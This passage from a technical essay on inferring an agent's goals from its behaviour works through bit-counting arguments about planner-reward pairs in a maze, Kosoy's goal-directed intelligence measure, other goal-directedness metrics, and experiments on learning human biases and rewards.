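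Under KT, the repetition adds 30 million bits, so (p_g, R_π) depends entirely on the trick. The modified planner would also have to check the reward program only once and store the result. If a check takes 50 steps, repeating it in every cell adds 500,000 bits.

But KT doesn't help the intended pair either. The lookup table is so much faster than the path search that the best version of (p_π, 0) now takes only 220,010 bits. The intended planner could use the same table if it could recognise the exit reward from its source code, but it would still need its 400-bit path search for all the other reward functions. The intended pair would therefore be more than 400 bits longer than (p_π, 0). Without a penalty for running time, it was 15 bits shorter, so a heavy penalty reverses the result even when the agent makes no mistakes.

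Running time doesn't separate the intended pair from its negative either. A planner that looks for the route with the lowest total reward can run just as fast as one that looks for the highest.

### Kokotajlo's speed-based hypothesis

Kokotajlo wanted to include running time because he suspected that a prior based on length alone would favour bizarre explanations of a person's behaviour. Suppose a universe with simple laws eventually produces beings who simulate our universe and write out Kokotajlo's policy in flaming letters. A program could simulate that universe until the letters appear and read the policy from them. This program might be very short, but it would take an extremely long time to run. Since a human mind is finite, he thought a prior that favours speed would be more appropriate.

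Armstrong told Kokotajlo that the argument also works for a prior that counts running time. Kokotajlo agreed that if the argument succeeds for length, it succeeds for speed too. But he thought the second step, that the intended pair is well above the minimum, might fail when running time counts. A speed-based version of his Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis might then be true, meaning that running the intended planner on the intended reward is the simplest way to produce the policy once we count both length and time.

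Proposition 10 doesn't rule out the speed-based hypothesis, because it only shows that the contrived pairs are close to the minimum. Whether the hypothesis is plausible depends on how heavily we penalize running time. Under a light penalty like Kt's, the flaming letters lose their advantage if the simulation is long enough. Running for 2^1000 steps adds 1,000 bits to a program's total, while the path search in the maze adds only 23. Under a heavy penalty like KT's, storing answers has a lower total than planning, and the intended planner's ability to pursue other goals adds a lot to its total.

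Even if the hypothesis is true, (p_π, 0) can use the same fast program for the policy and ignore the reward. The intended pair's only advantage would be that it doesn't need a wrapper or the few steps to run one.

### Limits on one part

Another way to change the measure is to limit the complexity of the planner or the reward function separately. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that limiting only one of them doesn't help, because all the complexity of a contrived pair can be in the other.

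Suppose we limit the planner in the maze to 400 bits, just enough for the intended path search. If the greedy planner takes 35 of the 55 bits in the wrapper for (p_g, R_π), it is far below the limit. The pair's other 439 bits are in the reward function R_π, which has no limit. If we limit the reward function instead, (p_π, 0) passes however strict the limit is, because no reward function is simpler than 0.

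Some people have therefore suggested to Armstrong and Mindermann that the planner and the reward should be about equally complex. This would rule out all three standard contrived pairs, since each has one trivial part. Armstrong and Mindermann say that most such suggestions come from a wish to avoid their result rather than from a principled understanding of planners and rewards.

In the maze, the requirement also rules out the right answer. The intended planner takes 400 bits and the goal takes 14, because finding a way through a maze is much more complicated than wanting to leave it. We have no particular reason to expect a person's goals and reasoning to be equally complex either.

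The requirement doesn't even exclude contrived pairs in general. Armstrong and Mindermann split the states into two groups with some simple rule, then use (p_π, 0) in one group and (p_g, R_π) in the other. In the maze, the groups could be the northern and southern halves of the grid. The planner follows the policy in the north, whatever the reward, and chooses the action with the highest immediate reward in the south. The reward function is 0 in the north and equals R_π in the south. Together they produce the agent's policy in every cell, but we still can't learn from them what the agent wants.

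This is easiest to count when the policy was filled in by tossing coins. The planner then needs 10,000 bits to store the 5,000 northern moves, and the reward function needs another 10,000 to store the 5,000 southern moves. If the rule for telling north from south takes 15 bits, the pair takes about 20,080 bits, 80 more than the policy. We can also choose any other balance by moving the dividing line. Each row it moves shifts 100 cells, and therefore 200 bits, from one part to the other.

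The split can take more bits when the policy has a short program. In the original maze, the planner and the reward function both need the path search and the exit cell, even though each uses them for only half the grid. If we measure the two parts separately and add the results, as Kt and KT do, we count the 419-bit policy twice, and the split pair takes about 900 bits. If we measure the pair as a single program, both parts can share one copy of the policy, and the total is about 500 bits.

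Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their split pair may not be the simplest one that meets the requirement, but they see no reason to think a reasonable pair would be simpler.

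## Requiring the goal to be much shorter than the behaviour

All the measures so far add the length of the planner to the length of the goal, and the contrived pairs always come close to the shortest total. The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed comparing the goal with the behaviour instead. She would accept a goal only if it takes far fewer bits to describe than any policy that achieves it as well as the agent does. A contrived goal like R_π contains the whole policy, so it can't be much shorter than the policy.

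### Kosoy's definition

Kosoy points out that every policy π is optimal for some goal and some beliefs. The goal can reward only what π does, or the agent can believe that any departure from π leads to disaster. Optimality alone therefore can't show that an agent is goal-directed, so she also counts the bits needed to describe both the goal and the beliefs.

A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if, for some beliefs ζ and some utility function U, every policy π′ that does as well as π satisfies

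K(π′) ≥ D_KL(ζ₀||ζ) + K(U) + g.

The terms are as follows:

- ζ is a probability distribution over environments. A policy π′ does as well as π if its expected utility under ζ is at least as high.
- K(U) is the length of the shortest program for the utility function.
- ζ₀ is a simplicity prior over all computable environments, called the Solomonoff prior.
- D_KL(ζ₀||ζ), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures in bits how far ζ departs from ζ₀.
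- g is the number of bits by which even the shortest policy that does as well exceeds the goal and the beliefs together.

Since π does as well as itself, g can't exceed K(π). Kosoy suggests reading g as the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to its agency.

We can score the candidate goals for the maze agent that makes no mistakes. The agent knows the map, so we leave out its beliefs. We use the bit counts assumed earlier, with 5 bits for the zero reward and 8 for "always go north".

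| Candidate goal | Bits for the goal | Shortest policy that does as well | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reach the exit | 14 | 419 | 405 |
| R_π | 439 | 419 | −20 |
| 0 | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Stay in the maze (−R) | 18 | 8 | −10 |
| −R_π | 443 | 8 | −435 |

If a trip can start in any cell, a policy does as well as the agent at reaching the exit only if it takes a shortest route from every cell. We assume the agent's own policy, π, has the shortest description of all such policies. Only π itself does as well on R_π. The agent does as badly as possible on the two negated goals, so "always go north" does at least as well on them.

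The exit goal also wins in the empty grid, where it scores 74 − 14 = 60 and R_π again scores −20. The intended pair had lost there because its planner had abilities that the agent never used, and Kosoy's test doesn't count the bits needed to describe those abilities.

On the standard reading, the belief term D_KL(ζ₀||ζ) excludes dogmatic beliefs, because it is infinite if ζ rules out an environment that ζ₀ allows. But it penalises complicated beliefs very little. Suppose ζ gives a probability of 99% to an environment that punishes every departure from π, and distributes the other 1% as ζ₀ does. The divergence is then at most log₂ 100, or about 7 bits, however long π is. A policy with no sensible goal could therefore get a high score from this contrived belief.

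In a later version (2023), Kosoy takes the beliefs from the Solomonoff prior of a programming language M and replaces the two terms with K(U, M), the length of the goal and the language together. This seems to close the gap, because a language that gives the punishing environment a high weight has to contain most of the policy.

Leike and Hutter concluded from such environments that AIXI is a relative theory, dependent on the choice of language. Kosoy's score includes the bits needed to describe the language that supplies the beliefs. Changing the reference language used to measure those bits shifts the score by at most a constant.

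### The wrapper objection

A commenter asked whether a wrapper would defeat the test, since a few extra bits can turn any policy into a reward for following that policy. Kosoy replied that the reward function has to be much shorter than the policy, so adding even a few bits to the policy makes the reward far too long. The contrived goal has K(U) ≈ K(π), so g ≈ 0.

The commenter then argued that no reward function could be much shorter than the policy, because a short wrapper, in effect the greedy planner, turns the contrived reward back into the policy. If the wrapper has length e, then K(π) ≤ K(U) + e, so any trick that compresses the reward also compresses the policy.

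The inequality is correct for contrived rewards. For R_π in the maze, it gives 419 ≤ 439 + e. But the 14 bits that specify the exit cell don't give the right move in any other cell. Getting from this goal to the policy takes a 400-bit path search, not a short wrapper. Kosoy's test only requires that some goal be much shorter than the policies that achieve it, and the contrived goal's low score doesn't prevent another goal from scoring well.

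Some policies, such as the table filled in by tossing coins, have no such goal. R_π is about as long as the table, and a short goal doesn't qualify because some simple policy will probably achieve it as well as the table does. Kosoy conjectures that chance rarely produces intelligence. More precisely, the expected score of a randomly generated policy should be at most about the complexity of the process that generates it.

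### "The best policy for U" is also short

The commenter's inequality becomes a more serious problem if we replace the wrapper with a planner. "Follow the best policy for U" is itself a description of a policy. If some program can find the best policy for any goal, then

K(best policy for U) ≤ K(U) + K(planner) + O(1).

So no agent can score much more than the length of this planner, whatever its goal. The maze agent's score of 405 bits is the 400-bit path search plus the 5-bit instruction to run it. In a maze of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, the policy takes 425 bits and the goal takes 20, so the score is still 405. In a language where path search is a built-in function that takes 5 bits, the score falls to 10.

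Kosoy made this point when she proposed the measure. Description length is defined only up to a constant, so she wanted a score that could grow without limit, and she found two ways to get one.

One way relies on the Solomonoff prior being uncomputable. Each environment in it is computable, but no program can compute the whole prior, partly because no program can determine in general which programs halt. "The best policy for U under ζ₀" therefore describes a policy that no program can carry out. This policy, AIXI, has an infinite score.

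Computable policies can still have arbitrarily high scores. A program can approximate the prior better if it contains some digits of Chaitin's constant, the probability that a random program halts. The first n binary digits determine which programs of up to n bits halt, but storing them takes about n bits. These digits don't help in the maze, where an ordinary program can find the best route.

A commenter on Kosoy's 2023 research agenda argued that some very strong optimisers would still score low. One example is a program that approximates AIXI for a goal U, with an accuracy that depends on a number n. The general algorithm takes C bits, so the program takes C + K(U) + K(n) bits. If n is A(k, k), where A is the Ackermann function, then K(n) is only about log₂ k bits, even though the function grows so fast that nobody could write out A(4, 4) in full.

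To limit this program's score, take the goal V on which it scores highest:

1. If V is at most C bits shorter than U, or is longer than U, the program's own length limits the score to about 2C + log₂ k.
2. If V is more than C bits shorter than U, the same algorithm aimed at V should do at least as well on V. That program takes C + K(V) + log₂ k bits, so the score is at most about C + log₂ k.

With C = 1,000 and k = 1,000, the score is at most about 2,010 bits, even though the program optimises far more thoroughly than any physical computer could. The commenter said this was not a proof, because the second case assumes that the program aimed at V does better. Kosoy said the commenter's point was important and that she already knew about it. She expects the version without limits on computation to be only a toy model, and said a realistic version would have to count computation.

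### Putting a price on computation

The other way to let the score grow is to count computation. Kosoy represents a policy as a circuit with finite memory, written out by a program. She counts the program's length, the time and memory the circuit uses, and the time and memory the program needs to write it out. In machine learning, running the circuit and writing it out correspond roughly to running a trained system and training it.

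Kosoy takes the logarithm of the times, as Kt does, then multiplies each quantity by a weight and adds the results. Searching through all strings of n bits then adds about as much to the total as storing n bits.

The reason for penalising running time is clearest in tasks where a program can check any proposed answer. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) explains that trying every candidate will eventually solve such a task, but takes time exponential in the length of the answer. So a very short program can be an excellent problem-solver if we ignore how long it takes.

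Suppose an agent solves many puzzles of this kind. Checking an answer takes 2^10 steps, finding one takes 2^60, and each doubling of the time costs 1 bit. The goal "give a correct answer" includes 10 bits for time, and a policy that searches for the answer includes 60. The difficulty of the search therefore adds 50 bits to the score. A contrived goal that rewards the agent's own answers gains nothing, because it has to run the agent's search to calculate the reward. (With only one puzzle, a rival policy could store the answer instead of searching for it.)

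The score can now grow with the difficulty of the task, but it also depends on the penalties. The problems Kosoy left open include how much computation it would take to evaluate g.

### Can one policy still have several goals?

Several goals might still explain a high-scoring agent's behaviour equally well. Kosoy conjectured in 2023 that this would not happen in the ideal case. If AIXI has the same policy for two computable utility functions, then around any given history, one function should be a positive multiple of the other plus a constant.

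A reader gave the example of an AI that plays Go, where changing the value of some strange position from −1 to −1.01 shouldn't affect the winning strategy. Kosoy agreed that the conjecture was false as stated. We can copy a utility function but set it to zero after some action the policy never takes, and the policy will still be optimal.

She suggested several repairs. One was to let the utility depend only on what the agent observes, not on its actions. Another was to compare the two functions only on histories the policy produces. She noted that this might not be enough for an AI that has to pursue the same goals better than the person does. Such an AI would act differently from the person, so it would need to know the value of histories that the person's policy never produces.

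Another reader argued that the first repair fails, using an example with two utility functions. Both increase, at different rates, with the number of times a certain observation occurs in a row at the start. Under plausible assumptions about the prior, always taking the same action is best for both, though neither function is a rescaled version of the other. This policy is so simple that its score is close to zero, so the example doesn't show what happens for agents with high scores, but the reader suspected that the problem would remain.

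Kosoy had earlier made a less demanding conjecture, that if an agent pursues two goals with high enough intelligence, the best policy for one should be nearly the best for the other. She presented this as opposing Armstrong's thesis that we can't deduce preferences from behaviour alone. A commenter objected that the conjecture still wouldn't identify the agent's utility function. Kosoy replied that a helper doesn't need to identify the function, as long as the helper's behaviour serves it well. She thought her formal statement of this conjecture was probably false too, but that another version might hold.

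### What the test assumes about the planner

Kosoy's test measures how well the agent achieves a goal and treats doing well as evidence for that goal, which is why wanting to stay in the maze scored −10. The test doesn't include a planner that could be biased or perverse. An agent that really wanted to stay but planned as badly as possible would have the same policy and the same scores.

The test therefore removes the negated pair by making what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption about the planner. The assumption is plausible for people, who usually do better than the worst they could, but it doesn't come from simplicity.

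The assumption causes more trouble when the agent makes systematic mistakes. One example is the agent with 100 unpatterned mistakes and 100 unpatterned tastes. Its intended goal is to reach the exit and satisfy the tastes, which takes 14 + 960 = 974 bits. Suppose a perfect route-finder that satisfies only half the tastes does as well on this goal as the agent, because it avoids the agent's mistakes. If listing that half takes about 500 bits, this policy takes about 919 bits, and the intended goal scores at most about −55. The goal of only reaching the exit scores 405. A helper that relied on the test would therefore correct the tastes along with the mistakes.

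*Finding Goals in the World Model*, a 2022 proposal that draws on Kosoy's work, proposes a way to handle irrational people. It gives simpler utility functions more prior weight, then multiplies that weight by a factor that increases with how intelligently the person pursues the function. It measures intelligence as the negative logarithm of the probability that a random policy would do at least as well. The method is meant to make a low intelligence score a better explanation of a person's irrational acts than odd exceptions in the utility function.

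The proposal leaves open how much weight to give intelligence relative to simplicity, and suggests experiments with simple agents to find out. We can try different weights in the maze. If random policies come from a simplicity prior, the intelligence score is roughly the length of the shortest policy that does as well. We multiply this length by the weight and subtract the length of the goal.

| Candidate goal | Equal weight | Intelligence counted twice |
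| --- | --- | --- |
| Reach the exit | 405 | 824 |
| Exit and tastes (intended) | −55 | 864 |
| R_π | −20 | 2,125 |

Doubling the weight puts the intended goal ahead of the exit goal, but R_π is then far ahead of both. R_π overtakes the exit goal at a weight of about 1.25, while the intended goal does so only at about 1.9. In this example, no weight puts the intended goal first.

*Finding Goals in the World Model* also acknowledges that people might score very low on the utility functions they would endorse. The method would then return some simple function whose best outcomes they would reject. Its developers thought it more likely that people pursue their goals well enough for the method to work, but said this would need testing.

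Kosoy also notes that we can presumably infer a goal accurately only if the agent's score is extremely high, but such an agent is already close to optimal, so a helper could improve little. If the score is lower, the helper's mistakes about the goal might cancel out the benefit of its better planning.

Kosoy's main answer is that the helper could have more computing power than the person. The person's policy might be the best one possible with limited computation, and the helper could look for the best policy with more. This could work for errors caused by a lack of time or memory. For hyperbolic discounting, she says the framework might need an extension, or a person's successive selves might behave enough like a single agent for the simple model to work.

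### How other measures exclude contrived goals

When Orseau and colleagues compare agents with devices, they count no bits for the planner and give each utility function u of length ℓ(u) a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ(u)). In the maze, describing the agent by its exit goal therefore takes 14 bits, and describing it as a device takes 419. The difference is 405 bits, the same as Kosoy's score. Describing the agent by R_π takes 439 bits, only 20 more than the device description.

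Orseau and colleagues also consider a prior for devices that penalises running time. Agent descriptions would then have an unfair advantage, because their planning time is not penalised, and everything might look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest reducing the weight of each goal to 2^(−2ℓ(u)). This doubles the penalty for the exit goal to 28 bits and the penalty for R_π to 878 bits. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) writes the weight more generally as 2^(−λℓ(u)), where a larger λ penalises long goals more heavily.

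In their experiments, Orseau and colleagues considered only four goals, none of them contrived. Each goal was to reach a balloon of a particular colour. The planner takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and another action otherwise, which allows for some mistakes. One agent took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, and the method still favoured the agent description by about 98,000 to 1.

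Another agent set off towards one balloon and then switched to another. Describing it as an agent with a single fixed goal explained this path worse than describing it as a device, by a factor of about 10^12. When Orseau and colleagues allowed the goal to change, the agent description explained the path much better than the device description. So the result depended on which departures from steady planning they allowed for.

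Their formula also covers every value of ε from 0 to 1, and at ε = 1 the agent always avoids the best action. If there are two actions, an agent that always takes the worse one gets the same probability as one that always takes the better one. If there are four actions and one is best, avoiding it leaves three possibilities, so explaining the behaviour this way takes about 1.6 extra bits per step to specify which action the agent took.

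MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, exclude contrived goals without penalising length. Their score measures how much better we can predict an agent's actions by assuming it is noisily rational in pursuing some utility function than by guessing at random. Suppose a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, it scores 0.19. If it always does, it scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

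If the utility function could depend on the agent's own actions, R_π would give every deterministic policy the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore let the utility depend only on other variables, such as the agent's position. This rules out R_π, because a reward for being in a certain cell can't depend on which move the agent makes there.

The protection depends on the choice of variables. In our maze, the agent's positions before and after a move show which move it made, so a utility function that included both positions could reward following π after all. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is highly sensitive to this choice. They say that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs would tell us little.

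The measure also can't distinguish a goal from its negative. A mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the same score for wanting it, 0.69, as a mouse that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that one could give a negative score to any policy that does worse than random, but for simplicity they don't.

In one of their experiments, the agent had to reach a goal region in a small grid with a cliff. They made the task easier by enlarging the region from one square to four. The score for the true goal fell, because more policies now did well on it. The highest score they found by searching over utility functions stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and so looked as if it were aiming only for those. The measure therefore gave a higher score to a narrower goal than the one the agent was pursuing, even though the utility function could not depend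 on the agent's actions.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that this kind of ambiguity is general. A mouse that goes to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or something to eat. They conclude that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, and that a score only measures how well a chosen model fits the system. A penalty on length would favour the goal with the shortest description, but the mouse might want one of the others.

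Some recent studies of language models avoid the problem by giving the model a goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) sets tasks such as building a tower of blocks, and compares the model's performance with what its capabilities would allow, so a model that measures blocks badly doesn't get a lower score just because its tower is worse. A score of 1 means the model makes full use of its capabilities, 0 means it does no better than random, and a negative score means it does worse than random.

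*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) places language-model agents in grids with a known goal and measures how often they choose an optimal move. The agents did worse in larger grids and in grids with more obstacles, and their accuracy fell steadily with distance from the goal, up to about 20 steps. The study measures how well an agent pursues the goal it was given, but it doesn't test whether an observer could have inferred that goal from the agent's behaviour.

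## Adding information that behaviour does not contain

If the intended pair has a large excess, an observer won't find it by preferring short explanations or by collecting a longer record of behaviour, so somebody has to supply the missing bits. Armstrong and Mindermann call this extra information normative assumptions. They concern which reward functions are likely, or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and nobody could learn them from observation alone.

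People seem to make such assumptions all the time. The no-free-lunch result applies to human observers as much as to computer programs, yet people regularly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity. Armstrong also thinks these shared assumptions are why splitting behaviour into goals and mistakes feels easy. It is easy for someone who already has a human sense of what others think and want, but nobody knows how to write that sense as a program.

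### Two bits and the near-copies

Armstrong told Kokotajlo that the degenerate pairs themselves didn't worry him much, because two bits of information would rule them all out. In the discussion of his earlier post, he gave two statements that would be enough. One is that people have preferences and are neither always rational nor always anti-rational, which excludes the zero reward, R_π and −R_π. The other is that a person's apparent preference is genuine, which excludes the intended reward with its sign reversed.

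But many similar pairs satisfy both statements. For the maze agent whose 200 odd moves had to be sorted case by case into mistakes and preferences, the intended pair takes 2,336 bits and (p_g, R_π) takes 2,200. We can change (p_g, R_π) in one cell so that the planner picks the action with the lowest reward there and the reward function gives −1 to the agent's own move. The new pair produces the same policy, and under it the agent has preferences and makes one mistake. If the exception takes 30 bits, including 14 to name the cell, the new pair takes 2,230 bits, still 106 fewer than the intended pair. There is one such pair for each of the 10,000 cells.

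We could exclude these and other near-copies too, but Armstrong thinks an observer who excluded enough of them would in effect have written the intended reward by hand.

### A few general constraints

Some of Armstrong's readers replied that nobody has to reject bad rewards one at a time. One proposed requiring that the person do much better than chance according to the reward, that the reward be short, and that the planner run quickly. Each rule excludes an enormous number of pairs. For the agent with 200 odd moves, a limit of 1,000 bits on the reward would remove R_π and all 10,000 near-copies together but keep the intended reward, which is 974 bits long.

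Other bad pairs would also pass. One has the exit as its only goal and treats all 200 odd moves as mistakes. Its reward takes 14 bits, the agent scores well on it, and the planner runs quickly. This pair is also 196 bits shorter than the intended one, because it doesn't sort the moves. The reader who proposed the rules also noticed that the rules tend to pick out simple subgoals that are useful for many purposes. For example, somebody who earns money to support a family might appear to want only money.

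Another reader doubted that anyone could state "better than chance" correctly. Suppose people's actions make a terrible future more likely than random actions would, for reasons nobody understands yet. An AI that relied on the rule might infer that people want that future.

One participant turned the idea into a scoring rule for planner-reward pairs. A pair gains points if it predicts what the person does and if its reward function assigns higher reward to actions the person takes than to actions they avoid. It loses points for the length of its planner and reward function. The participant wanted prediction and a short reward function to count most.

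We now apply this rule to the maze agent that makes no mistakes, using one move it makes and one it avoids in each cell. All the pairs below predict every move, so prediction doesn't affect their order. We keep the earlier bit counts and assume that only one cell leads into the exit, and that each point of reward and each bit of the planner counts once.

| Pair | Points from the reward | Planner bits | Reward bits | Score if reward bits count 10 times | Score if they count 100 times |
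| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intended pair | 1 | 400 | 14 | −539 | −1,799 |
| (p_π, 0) | 0 | 424 | 5 | −474 | −924 |
| (p_g, R_π) | 10,000 | 35 | 439 | 5,575 | −33,935 |

R_π ranks first under the lighter penalty because it gives a point for every correct move, whereas the exit reward gives almost every step the same −0.01. Under the heavier penalty, the reward of 0 ranks first because it is the shortest. No other penalty on the reward's length puts the intended pair first. The rule might work better if it counted all the reward that a move eventually leads to, but calculating that requires an assumption about how the agent plans its later moves.

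Armstrong and this participant agreed that a few obvious constraints rule out many rewards, but disagreed about whether the remaining rewards would be safe. Armstrong said he would need to see the constraints written out before he had any confidence in them.

Counting bits shows what their disagreement depends on. Suppose that a list of constraints takes m bits to write, that a program can check them, and that only the intended pair passes. A short program could then start from π*, go through the compatible pairs and output the one that passes. The excess therefore can't be much larger than m:

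K(p, R | π*) ≤ m + O(1).

No 1,000-bit list of constraints can single out the intended pair if the excess is 100,000 bits, but a short list could be enough if the excess is a few hundred bits. A helper might also do well with many slightly different pairs. If it could safely use any of 2^50 pairs, the constraints could be about 50 bits shorter, because they wouldn't have to distinguish between those pairs.

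### What people say about themselves

What people say is one obvious source of information. A participant in the discussion of Kokotajlo's post suggested requiring an explanation to fit what people say about themselves as well as what they do. Someone watching television might say that they would be exercising if they were more rational. People would also deny that they want nothing at all, which seems to rule out the zero reward.

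Armstrong answered that speech is behaviour too, so the indifferent planner reproduces every word. To use a statement as evidence about the person's goals, an observer has to assume something about when people tell the truth and what their words refer to.

In the maze, though, speech can greatly reduce the number of bits that somebody has to add. Suppose the agent with 200 odd moves can also correctly answer whether each move is a mistake or a taste. Its answers contain the 196 bits of sorting and are part of its policy, so every compatible pair must now include those bits. If the code for answering takes 15 bits, the policy grows from 2,145 bits to 2,356, and (p_π, 0) grows to 2,366. The intended pair already contains the sorting, so it grows by only 15 bits, to 2,351. That makes it 15 bits shorter than (p_π, 0), when before it was 181 bits longer.

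Armstrong's objection still applies, because other pairs do equally well. Under one that also takes about 2,351 bits, all 200 moves are mistakes and the agent gives a false answer for half of them. An observer can exclude this pair by assuming that the agent's answers are true, and that assumption might take only a few bits to write.

Human answers are less consistent. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's assessments of their own values changed with the order of the questions. In another experiment, people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side.

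### Alice's two poker programs

An observer could also look at how the agent reaches its decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player called Alice. Xavier O'Rourke developed the example, according to *Poker example not deducing someone's preferences*.

Alice is playing Texas Hold'em against Bob and has to call or fold. She has a full house, three kings and two tens, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. If his two cards were random, the chance of that would be 1 in 990. But Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice may want to win the money, or she may want to lose so that Bob feels good and likes her, and in this hand those two rewards are exact opposites.

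Alice calls. She could be a money-maximiser who has worked out the odds from the cards, or she could be in love and have concluded from Bob's confidence that he will win. Armstrong and Mindermann write a short program for each case:

- The money program estimates Alice's chance of winning from the cards, and calls if it is above 0.5.
- The love program estimates her chance of winning from Bob's behaviour, and calls if it is below 0.5.

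Someone who could read the program would know which Alice it was. Using the program this way means giving up the idea that only the policy matters, because two programs with the same output for every input could then count as having different goals. Armstrong accepts this in *Three anchorings number attitude and taste*. He finds it most promising to assume that we can rely on people's mental models of themselves and each other. He is somewhat hopeful because people often agree that somebody is being irrational.

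But reading the program helps only if its variables mean what their names suggest. Suppose we remove the names from the love program. It now calculates a number x from Bob's behaviour and calls if x is below 0.5. If x is Alice's chance of winning, she wants to lose. If x is Bob's chance of winning, she wants the money and thinks his confidence is a bluff. The code is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from it what x refers to. Philosophers and AI researchers call this the symbol grounding problem. In a human brain, an observer would have to find the variables before asking what they mean.

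The observer could check whether x tends to be high in hands that Alice wins. But if Alice is bad at reading people, x might be her estimate of her chance of winning and still be a poor predictor of whether she wins. The observer would have to assume that her beliefs are reasonably accurate, which is another assumption about the planner.

The programs can also be harder to classify than these two. *Figuring out what Alice wants part II* describes an Alice who takes a weighted average of an estimate from the cards and an estimate from Bob's behaviour. Suppose she puts her chance of winning at 0.999 from the cards and 0.1 from Bob's manner. With a weight of 0.8 on the cards, her combined estimate is 0.82, and she calls if she wants money. With a weight of 0.2, it is 0.28, and she calls if she wants Bob. So an observer who knows only that she uses both kinds of evidence still can't tell what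 she wants.

The poker example is weaker than it looks as an argument about complete policies. The two programs agree in this hand but not in every hand, since only one of them responds to the cards. Armstrong concedes in *Figuring out what Alice wants* that the doubt about Alice doesn't really last outside this narrow situation. For example, watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would resolve the doubt for most people, but only because they assume she isn't trying to fail.

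### Learning the planner from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested how much an assumption about the planner helps. They simulated agents moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares had a positive or negative reward. One agent planned perfectly, two discounted hyperbolically, one looked only a few steps ahead, and two were overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each agent also had a noisy version, making twelve in all.

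Shah and colleagues assumed that an agent plans the same way in similar grids. This doesn't exclude the negated pair, so they also assumed either that the observer knows the agent's reward in some of the grids or that the agent is close to optimal.

Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the agent's planning from 7,000 examples with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 new grids. When no rewards were known, they first trained the network on 7,000 simulated examples of perfect planning, then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together to fit 8,000 examples from the biased agent. They scored each method by planning perfectly for the inferred reward and measuring the true reward collected, as a percentage of the maximum.

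| What the observer does | Average over twelve agents |
| --- | --- |
| Assumes perfect rationality | 67.0% |
| Assumes noisy rationality | 79.7% |
| Learns the planner from known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learns planner and reward together, starting from a near-optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learns planner and reward together, starting from an untrained planner | 2.6% |

The last two rows differ only in the starting point, so the assumption that the agent is close to optimal accounts for almost the whole score. Prediction accuracy would not have revealed the problem. For the agent that planned perfectly, the planner and reward learned from the untrained start predicted 72.4% of its moves after the walls had changed, compared with 63.6% for those learned from the near-optimal start. But using the reward from the untrained start yielded 2.6% of the maximum, compared with 88.5% for the reward from the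 near-optimal start.

Shah and colleagues judged that the neural network's approximate planning did more harm than learning the biases did good. When they replaced the network with an exact planner, the inferred reward for the perfect agent collected 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the network that learned from known rewards. Averaged over all twelve agents, however, the exact planner's figure was only 71.9%, because it did very badly with some of the noisy agents. In these grids, learning the planner was worth the loss of precision unless the observer already knew that the agent made few random errors.

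Fitting a much simpler planner can also help. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* (2022) kept the noisy-rational model but estimated people's reliability from human data instead of using a default value. This improved the inferred rewards even when people had systematic biases. Overestimating people's rationality could make the inferred rewards much worse.

### Learning the answer directly

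In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) dropped the planner and trained a neural network to predict rewards directly from behaviour, using examples of behaviour paired with the true rewards. For every type of agent on the grids from Shah and colleagues' experiment, this did at least as well as learning the planner from known rewards, and it came close to the maximum.

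They also tested a simulated robot arm with demonstrations that would mislead most other methods. In one test, the arm had to reach a goal, but the demonstrator drew circles around the goal's mirror image. A score of 1 means the arm is at the goal, and 0 means it is no closer than when it started. The arm scored 0.93 with the inferred rewards and 0.96 with the true rewards. Three methods that imitate the demonstrator scored between −0.93 and −1.81, so the arm ended up much farther from the goal than it began.

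In another test, the arm had to pick up an object and carry it to the goal. The demonstrator only gestured towards the goal and never touched the object. The inferred rewards scored 0.82, the true rewards 0.90, and the imitation methods about 0.

These are the best results here for inferring goals from systematically wrong behaviour, and they don't require a near-optimal demonstrator. The information comes from the labels. For each test, Schwarzer and colleagues used 1,280 training tasks with 10,000 labelled states each, or 12.8 million labels. With 80 tasks and 100 labels per task, the score for the circling demonstrator fell to 0.50. When that demonstrator had to indicate where to carry an object, the score fell from 0.78 to 0.02.

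The method also needs people to behave the same way during training and use. A network trained on the circling demonstrator would presumably send the arm to the wrong side if somebody pointed at the goal itself. Researchers can look up the true reward in a simulation, but for human beings, somebody would have to decide what each person in the training data really wanted, so the labels would introduce the normative assumptions.

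The alternative is to keep assuming a particular planner and hope that small errors in it don't matter. Schwarzer and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Skalse and Abate that an observer who assumes noisy rationality correctly identifies the best policies, even with unlimited data, only if the person takes the best actions most often. Hong and colleagues (2023) found that when actions vary continuously, an arbitrarily small error in the model of the person can lead to an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward.

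### Testing the person

An observer who can change a person's circumstances can sometimes identify a bias. *From Observation to Intervention* considers a user who repeatedly chooses between options with unknown chances of success, and an observer who sees only the choices. Suppose the user remembers every success correctly but mistakes half the failures for successes. An option that succeeds 40% of the time then seems to succeed 70% of the time. This user behaves exactly like an unbiased one whose options really succeed that often, so no amount of watching can distinguish them.

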